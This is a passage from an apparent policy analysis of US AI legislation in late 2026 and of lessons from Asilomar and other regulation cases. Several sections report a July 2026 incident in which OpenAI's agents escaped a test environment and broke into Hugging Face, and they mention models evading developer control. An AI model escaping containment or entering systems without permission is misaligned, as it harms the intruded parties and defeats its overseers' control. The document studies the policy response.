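Members of Congress then tried to trade an override of state laws for federal standards. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The draft became the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced on July 23. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the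 bill would have set national standards for audits, incident reports and risk assessments to avoid a patchwork of state rules.

By December Trahan had released a revised version without Obernolte as a formal sponsor, and neither her bill nor its two main rivals would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. The summer's incidents made it harder to argue that states should defer to federal law, and some legislators now treat a federal law as a minimum that states can exceed. But the override had been the main benefit of a federal bill for the industry and many Republicans, and without it a bill may not get the votes it needs. Disputes over whether federal law should override state law also stalled the recombinant DNA bills and held up the oil spill law for years.

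### The federal bills of December 2026

In *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, Bullis (2026) counted dozens of AI bills in both chambers by September, some to regulate the industry and some to help it grow. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) reported that none of the eleven bills that cleared committee had reached the House floor by mid-September. One bipartisan bill, described in *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026), would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems.

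Four other proposals show how far apart the remedies for catastrophic risk can be.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Main provisions | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Independent organisations check models; no binding federal safety standards | Revised version of a July bill |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Developers need approval before they release an advanced model; independent organisations check it | Announced December 3 |
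| SAFE AI Act | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Government evaluators inside companies; binding standards; liability for what models do to third parties | Discussion draft |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Senator Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar | Outlaws superintelligent AI and systems with listed warning traits; pauses advanced development | Introduced in September |

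The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act goes further than the other two by letting the government limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research, but say the Act's main weakness is that most of its provisions would take 18 months to start. They describe the MONITOR Act's licences as a formal version of what the Trump administration already does, although the administration's review of new models is officially voluntary.

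Sanders and Casar's ban is the simplest remedy but the hardest to define. An article in Reason objected that its wording would criminalise today's AI, because existing systems already show some of the listed traits. Legislators who banned human cloning could name the procedure they were banning, but there is no agreed test for superintelligence. A ban must therefore either list traits that current models may share or wait until someone has built a superintelligence.

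The July break-in by OpenAI's agents has at least changed how sponsors argue. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs cites models that break out of test environments and hack other companies. Maloy avoids that language, saying that companies should show "they've done their homework" and praising the room the bill leaves for Utah. Jacobs, a Democrat, thus frames the bill around public danger, while Maloy, a Republican, frames it around clear rules and local control. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Senator Adam Schiff (2026) instead compares AI to social media, which he says Congress left to regulate itself and failed to control.

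None of these proposals is likely to become law in its present form. They will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, when Democrats are due to take control of both chambers. The sponsors will then have to reintroduce them, with friendlier committees but the same president. Meanwhile, without a statute, a White House body called the SI Force has told developers of the most capable models to hire outside safety auditors by December 31.

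### Regulatory capture

*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported on December 2 that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all called on a single day for strict limits on their own industry. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) adds that OpenAI's leaders wanted laboratories to prove their safety measures before building smarter systems. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) shared David Sacks's suspicion of regulatory capture and suggested that the companies might simply want to block new competitors.

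The charge contains two suspicions. One is that big companies want rules so strict that small ones can't afford to comply. Supporters of the FRONTIER Act can fairly answer that its duties grow with the size of the developer. Its Republican co-sponsor Scott Franklin said it was aimed only at the handful of companies that build the most advanced models. A start-up below the threshold would bear little of the cost. The answer is weaker for a firm about to cross the threshold and compete with the leaders.

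Critics also suspect that companies want weak federal rules to replace strong state ones, and they can cite a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which Politico published in October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes its terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control. Laboratories could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

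Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, writes that Anthropic's draft bill would arguably have made a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law. The Commerce Department would have needed a federal court order, and the court would have had to consider the harm an order might do to the developer and its users. The draft did not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model on the market. Evaluators could have certified themselves. The draft would also have overridden AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, and prevented state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

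Hashim credits the draft with good provisions on security, escaped models and automated research. Anthropic said the bill reflected policies it had promoted openly since June. After the criticism, its head of federal affairs conceded that the override language was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. By early December, Dario Amodei had publicly proposed that the government be able to block training as well as release.

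A company did try to write rules that would have protected it, and it backed down when outsiders read them. That is a reason to scrutinise drafts closely, but not to reject a rule because a company asked for it. A trade association for bail insurers helped write Idaho's law on pretrial software because the software threatened to put them out of business by getting more defendants released without bail. The law still gave the public the right to inspect the tools. The better test is whether a bill binds companies in ways they did not request. Amodei had himself endorsed the idea behind the SAFE AI Act's government evaluators, but the act's liability rules are harder to describe as a favour to the industry.

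Company leaders may be losing influence. Curi (2026) reported in October, in *Washington's message to AI execs*, that lawmakers had come to see them as a political liability.

### Would party conflict mobilise voters?

Political scientists have evidence that party conflict over AI might draw more voters into the debate, and evidence that it might put them off. Borwein et al. surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians about who gains and who loses from AI. A significant share saw it as a threat that would harm consumers and replace workers. These beliefs already divided people along party lines, and they predicted support for policies that delay job losses over policies that help workers adapt. Borwein et al. conclude that politicians could easily exploit these divisions.

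*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. The researchers presented competing political accounts of how AI and automation affect the economy, then recorded participants' policy preferences and signatures on real Change.org petitions. Participants knew little about AI, expected it to hurt workers and wanted government to act. The political messages moved their policy preferences in the intended directions but made them less willing to take political action and reduced support for the more extreme petitions. Battiston and colleagues think this explains why politicians have hesitated to make AI a campaign issue.

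The two findings are compatible, since people can hold partisan beliefs about AI and still dislike attempts to mobilise them over it. The experiment is the stronger evidence on mobilisation because it measured what people did after they received a message. But participants encountered each message only once, whereas a campaign repeats its messages for months and attaches them to candidates. Both studies concern jobs and the economy, so neither shows how voters would respond to a party that campaigned on the risk of an AI catastrophe.

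Transformer, the newsletter that Hashim edits, published a poll in December in which voters wanted the next president to support an AI slowdown. Alongside it, Nathaniel Moran, the Republican co-sponsor of the kill switch bill, urged his party to answer voters' worries with safeguards that still let the country move fast. Trahan told Democrats not to wait until the 2028 election to deliver protections. Both asked their own parties for rules, so the parties could compete over who protects people better.

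## What the earlier cases suggest for governing AI risk

Most advice drawn from the earlier cases assumes that AI resembles them in the ways that matter. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) examined this assumption for recombinant DNA in 2015, when few officials took the danger from AI seriously.

### How closely AI resembles recombinant DNA

In *The Asilomar Conference*, a report for MIRI, Grace (2015) asked whether biologists in the 1970s had faced the same difficulties that made work on AI risk look unlikely to succeed. She took six such difficulties from a conversation with Alexander Berger of GiveWell, a charity evaluator. She also interviewed Paul Berg and David Baltimore, who had helped organise Asilomar, and the geneticist George Church, who had not attended.

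| Difficulty | Recombinant DNA in 1975 | AI risk, as Grace saw it in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| The danger is unlike earlier ones | Partly: the organisms were new, but the feared diseases and precautions were familiar | More so: people feared outcomes such as rule by machines |
| Few respected scientists are concerned | No: leading biologists raised the alarm | Yes: AI researchers rarely led the work |
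| The prediction is complicated | Yes | Yes, to a similar degree |
| The precautions are useful only if the danger is real | Mostly, apart from better laboratory habits | Mixed: some of the research had other uses |
| There is little chance to learn from mistakes | Yes | Yes |
| Work starts 15 years or more before the danger | No: biologists could already do the experiments | Yes |

The cases differed most in scientists' support and in timing. Baltimore told Grace that participants at Asilomar spent little time on dangers five or more years away. Both differences have shrunk since 2015. Geoffrey Hinton signed the 2023 extinction statement, and more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* in 2026. The latest warnings concern systems that companies are building now.

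Grace found that Asilomar met its immediate goals. She could not tell whether the rules would have prevented a disaster, because the dangers "appear to have been close to non-existent". MIRI noted that nobody had independently checked her conclusions. Berg and Baltimore were judging a meeting they had organised.

### Having a proposal ready

Berg's group told NIH what steps to take, and NIH took them. In 2023 governments likewise adopted the tests of AI models that campaigners had proposed, but not the pause. Many advocates conclude that they should draft measures before an opportunity arises, because officials will not have time to devise their own.

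The aftermath of the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents shows how short that time can be. OpenAI disclosed the incident on July 21. By July 24, Representatives Lieu and Moran had a kill switch bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, as Stan (2026) reported in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*. In The New York Sun's *Head of Company Hit by Rogue AI Model Backs Consequences for Attacks*, the chief executive of Hugging Face, the company the agents broke into, called for mandatory public reporting of attacks by AI agents but stopped short of supporting the bill.

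A proposal's readiness helps explain why officials adopt it, but doesn't make it good. Officials prefer measures they can administer, so they may choose model tests over limits on training even if the limits would reduce risk more. A ready proposal can also fail. The National Bioethics Advisory Commission gave Congress a workable ban on cloning babies in June 1997, and Congress never passed it.

### Finding an institution with leverage

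NIH could enforce its rules because it paid for most of the research. People who warn about a technology should therefore approach an institution that controls something the developers need. Such an institution is hard to find for AI because private companies pay for the most capable models, so no grant-maker can threaten to withdraw their funding.

Berg thought private money made the Asilomar approach unworkable. He wrote in 2008 that scientists at public institutions should work out rules with the public early, because once corporate scientists dominate a field "it will simply be too late". But Baltimore told Grace in an interview that everyone in industry had obeyed NIH's advisory committee, although companies were not required to. Grace adds that companies had strong incentives to comply and more money for safety than universities did. Still, biotechnology companies could follow laboratory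 rules and carry on with their business, whereas limits on training would delay AI companies' main product.

Legal liability could replace some of NIH's leverage. At Asilomar, a law professor's talk about negligence suits frightened the scientists into agreement. At a Senate hearing on September 30, 2026, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, proposed making AI developers pay for the damage their systems cause. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that a legal advocacy group had sued OpenAI the day before, asking a court to bar the company and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI calls the suit meritless.

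Liability law requires no new agency, and it covers companies that take no public money. But courts usually act after the harm, and no company could compensate the victims of a global catastrophe. Sundaram (2023) makes the same point about insurers in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, since they could not pay out after human extinction.

AI also moves faster than the institutions that might control it. NIH needed 23 months to answer Berg's request, and AI companies can release several generations of models in that time. The uses of AI fall under many agencies, including those responsible for cars, medicines, banks and weapons. The sponsors of the current federal bills disagree about which department should have the main authority. The shutdown bill would give it to Homeland Security, while three others would create a regulator in the Commerce Department.

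An existing law can save time if its wording covers the case. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that European law required OpenAI to report the July break-in but may not cover later incidents.

### Keeping clear of older party conflicts

The proposed American ban on cloning babies failed because legislators on both sides tied it to abortion. State bills on AI lost Republican votes when they touched on race or gave regulators strong powers. Advocates of rules on catastrophic risk could therefore do better if neither party becomes identified with the issue. They have managed this so far, and ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach* (2026) describes separate inquiries by Republicans and Democrats.

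International rivalry would remain even without domestic quarrels. Liu reports that senators at the September hearing split over whether slowing AI would give China the lead. Rivalry makes restraint difficult even for people who agree about the danger, because each country fears that the other will carry on. The biologists of 1974 had less of this problem because scientists from many countries came to Asilomar and governments were not publicly racing to splice genes.

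The biologists' pause may also have been less complete than it looked. Sundaram writes that scientists kept to it "as far as it is possible to know". In the 1970s the Soviet Union was building a secret biological weapons programme, which later engineered pathogens. An AI agreement would need a way to detect this kind of cheating, which the biologists never had to provide.

Advocates who avoid race, jobs and policing to stay out of party conflict lose allies who care most about those subjects, and they may end up with rules that ignore the harms AI already causes.

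### The case for expecting a warning shot

In debates about AI, a warning shot is an incident bad enough to make governments act but not so bad that it is too late to respond. Other fields have had similar incidents. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act after the Exxon Valdez ran aground, and China made it a crime to implant edited embryos after He Jiankui's announcement.

The July break-in is the best test so far. Dempsey describes a "policy and regulatory whirlwind" of lawsuits and investigations in *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*. He adds that reports of similar behaviour by other laboratories' systems followed, with one account putting the number of incidents in the tens of thousands. Kapko (2026) reports in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* that Hawley used recent warnings about existential risk to support his inquiry. An event and experts'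 warnings can reinforce each other. In *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, Toh (2026) wants Congress to look for systemic failures, much as crash investigators do, and to use the findings to write rules.

Some people think governments can act on AI risk before a disaster. *Warning shots*, an essay in the newsletter The Real AI, argues that politicians could usually wait for other kinds of disaster to happen before acting because their own lives were not in danger, but that a single AI failure could kill them too. The essay compares AI to nuclear weapons, whose power governments understood before anyone had detonated one. A reader replied that most people change their minds after something visceral, not after an abstract prediction, and suggested realistic fictional scenarios as a substitute for a disaster.

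The nuclear comparison supports only part of the argument. Governments did give the bomb early attention, but that attention went into building it. According to the essay, the United States and the Soviet Union both claimed to want complete disarmament after the war but could not agree on the details.

### The case against counting on one

*Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026), an essay that supports MIRI's call for a halt, lists eight conditions for a warning shot to succeed. The incident must be likely, early enough, shocking, sudden and unexpected. People must blame AI for it and turn against further AI development, and a workable response must be ready.

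The essay then applies these conditions to possible AI disasters. If someone used AI to design a pandemic virus, investigators might never find out, since they still disagree about where COVID-19 came from. Governments would also want AI's help to develop vaccines, so the disaster could speed up AI development. An AI cyberattack on a power grid would be easier to trace, but officials would probably respond by buying AI for defence.

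The shock an incident causes also depends less on its technical seriousness than on how much it disrupts daily life. Hackers cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours in 2015, and few people outside the security field remember it. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. They never touched the pipeline's controls, but the company stopped pumping, drivers queued for petrol and the White House got involved.

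The eight conditions are very hard to meet, partly because the essay counts an incident as successful only if it leads to restraints on AI development that reduce extinction risk. An incident that led only to a new reporting law would not count, though the law might still be good. The essay's examples are a stronger argument against complacency than its list of conditions.

*Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, raises a different problem. It argues that a superintelligence capable of killing everyone would not make clumsy mistakes first, so any visible disaster would almost certainly come from a much weaker system. Officials might then write rules suited to that system. The argument assumes that a superintelligence would plan too well for anyone to stop it, which many experts reject. The July incident, in which agents escaped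 a test environment, also suggests that weaker systems can reveal behaviour people fear from stronger ones.

People may also learn the wrong lesson. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, argues that self-serving hype after the break-in steers regulators toward the wrong fixes. Something similar happened in 2014, when accidents with anthrax and smallpox helped bring about a pause in flu research that had not caused them. Another essay titled *Warning shots* asks whether a society with a degraded information environment can still recognize a warning. Public interest in hurricanes fell after COVID-19, which gives that worry a little support.

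*The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* argues that events mainly influence people who have already worked out what those events would mean, which fits the record of 2023. Its author immediately saw ChatGPT as a warning, after years of thinking about how AI capabilities would affect civilisation. Other warnings failed because even experts could not agree on what was happening.

*Preparing for a warning shot* argues that predictions and commitments made before such incidents could have a large effect, though it does not claim that the incidents are likely or would be enough. A company or legislator could state now which kind of incident would justify which measure. Opponents would then find it harder to redefine the incident afterwards, as both sides did after Three Mile Island.

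### Insiders, outsiders and the 2017 Asilomar principles

Biologists were believable in 1974 partly because they offered to stop their own experiments, but they were less reliable judges of whether those experiments were safe. Berg, Maxine Singer and James Watson all noticed that researchers thought their own work safe while agreeing that other people's might not be. Robert Pollack, who made the first telephone call, told an interviewer that he would probably have explained away his worries if his own work had been at stake. The usual conclusion is that governments need insiders to raise the alarm and outsiders to help decide what to do.

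The Future of Life Institute held its own invitation-only meeting at Asilomar in January 2017. Participants produced 23 voluntary principles on AI research, ethics and longer-term issues, which thousands of people later signed. The institute cited them in its 2023 letter calling for a pause.

In *Getting democracy wrong*, Blue and Hogan (2024) describe the meeting that produced the principles as one of many modelled on the 1975 Asilomar conference. In 2000 many of the original organisers returned to Asilomar with philosophers, lawyers and officials. They agreed that the old model no longer worked, because opinion about biotechnology had polarised and scientists had commercial interests in it. Later meetings on synthetic biology, climate engineering and gene editing included some ethicists and lawyers but, in Blue and Hogan's view, still left experts in control.

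Critics accuse the 2017 Asilomar meeting on AI of promoting longtermism, giving the public little say and strengthening the industry's hold over AI policy. The biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 worked at publicly funded institutions and discussed laboratory hazards they understood. The 2017 organisers had wealthy backers with a financial interest in AI and focused on speculative dangers, while critics such as Timnit Gebru were absent.

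The guest list was slightly broader than this suggests. The speakers included the economist Jeffrey Sachs and Anthony Romero, head of the American Civil Liberties Union, according to a participant's account published by the Future of Life Institute. Sundaram also treats the principles as only one part of the AI field's efforts to govern itself. In 2020, for example, a leading AI conference began requiring authors to describe the effects of their work on society.

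Blue and Hogan's most convincing point is about money. But a broader meeting would probably not have made the principles more effective, because no institution was waiting to turn them into rules the way NIH was in 1975. The 2025 anniversary meeting had a wider guest list but the same problem. The order in which people join may matter more than how many take part. NIH let specialists draft its guidelines, then opened the committee to lay members. The Cambridge review board examined a finished text and tightened it.

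### The cost of a false alarm

Officials can also give too much attention to a danger that turns out to be small. Recombinant DNA is the clearest example among these cases. Biologists postponed valuable experiments, and the rules took up much of the NIH director's time. Baltimore told Grace that fear of engineered weapons probably distracted people from natural germs, which he thought would make better weapons.

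The alarm also did some good, since the new rules made poorly trained molecular biologists learn to handle microbes safely. When Berg was asked on television in 1977 whether he regretted speaking out, he replied, "In that time and place it was the right thing to do." Distillations' *An Absolute Good?*, which tells this story, shows that he was reluctant to answer.

Grace points out that people can ask for caution without thinking a disaster is likely. A small chance of a very large harm can justify a precaution that later proves unnecessary. Scientists still disagree about whether the biologists of 1975 should have known better. Anyone can describe a very unlikely catastrophe, though, and officials who acted on every such story would run out of staff and money.

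Policy errors do less harm when they can be undone. NIH relaxed its guidelines within three years because it did not need Congress's approval. The National Bioethics Advisory Commission likewise wanted its proposed cloning ban to expire. A permanent law or treaty on AI would be harder to correct. But rules that are easy to loosen are also easy to revoke, as President Biden's reporting requirements for AI developers were.

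### Resilience instead of one decisive measure

The NIH rules relied on containment, which works better for bacteria than for software. A laboratory can seal its cabinets and destroy its cultures, but once a company publishes a model for anyone to download, it cannot take back the copies.

Partial containment is valuable against repeated small harms but nearly useless against a single unrecoverable one. Grace gives the example of dangerous organisms that escape about once a month, and better procedures that halve the rate. If the organisms cause stomach aches, the procedures halve the number of stomach aches. If one escape would destroy civilisation, they delay that by about a month.

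In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect very capable models to remain widely available because containment is difficult, so they want society to become better at withstanding misuse and failure. They call this resilience the most neglected defence and treat alignment, making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, as only one defence among many.

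Kapoor and colleagues argue that two opposing camps overlook this option. The first includes some company leaders and some of the industry's fiercest critics, who think superintelligence will overcome every obstacle and therefore concentrate on how fast capabilities grow. The second defends existing professions and rules against AI, which can gain time but can also block improvements. As an example, they cite resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

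Kapoor and colleagues want to reform institutions. AI may find new drugs quickly, for instance, while clinical trials still take years, so they would ask whether regulators could test drugs faster without giving up safety. The same approach applies to risk, since organisations can only absorb a shock if they can change how they work.

Narayanan and Kapoor set out the thinking behind this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they later wrote that they should have been clearer that resilience also helps with diffuse harms. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky apply the idea to critical infrastructure in *Load-Bearing* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper. They warn that American operators are adopting AI faster than they can protect against its risks.

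Resilience suits the way governments divide their work. Energy, health and transport agencies can each strengthen their own field without agreeing on a theory of superintelligence, and much of what they do would be useful even if the worst fears proved false. Resilience also depends less on a single bill or summit.

However, resilience attracts little attention. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* notes that governments have done surprisingly little since COVID-19 to stockpile protective equipment, monitor wastewater or clean indoor air. A pandemic that killed at least 15 million people did not persuade them to prepare for the next one, so a warning about AI may not lead them to prepare either. The essay also raises the concern that spending money on resilience will weaken the demand to slow AI down.

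Kapoor and colleagues disagree with MIRI mostly about whether one AI system could overwhelm every defence before institutions respond. If it could, preventing its creation is the only policy that would work. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI's effects to arrive only as fast as people and organisations change, which would leave time to adapt. As evidence that AI cannot yet automate its own research, they cite a test in which expert reviewers rejected papers written by AI agents. They plan to repeat the test with newer models, and the results could quickly weaken their case.
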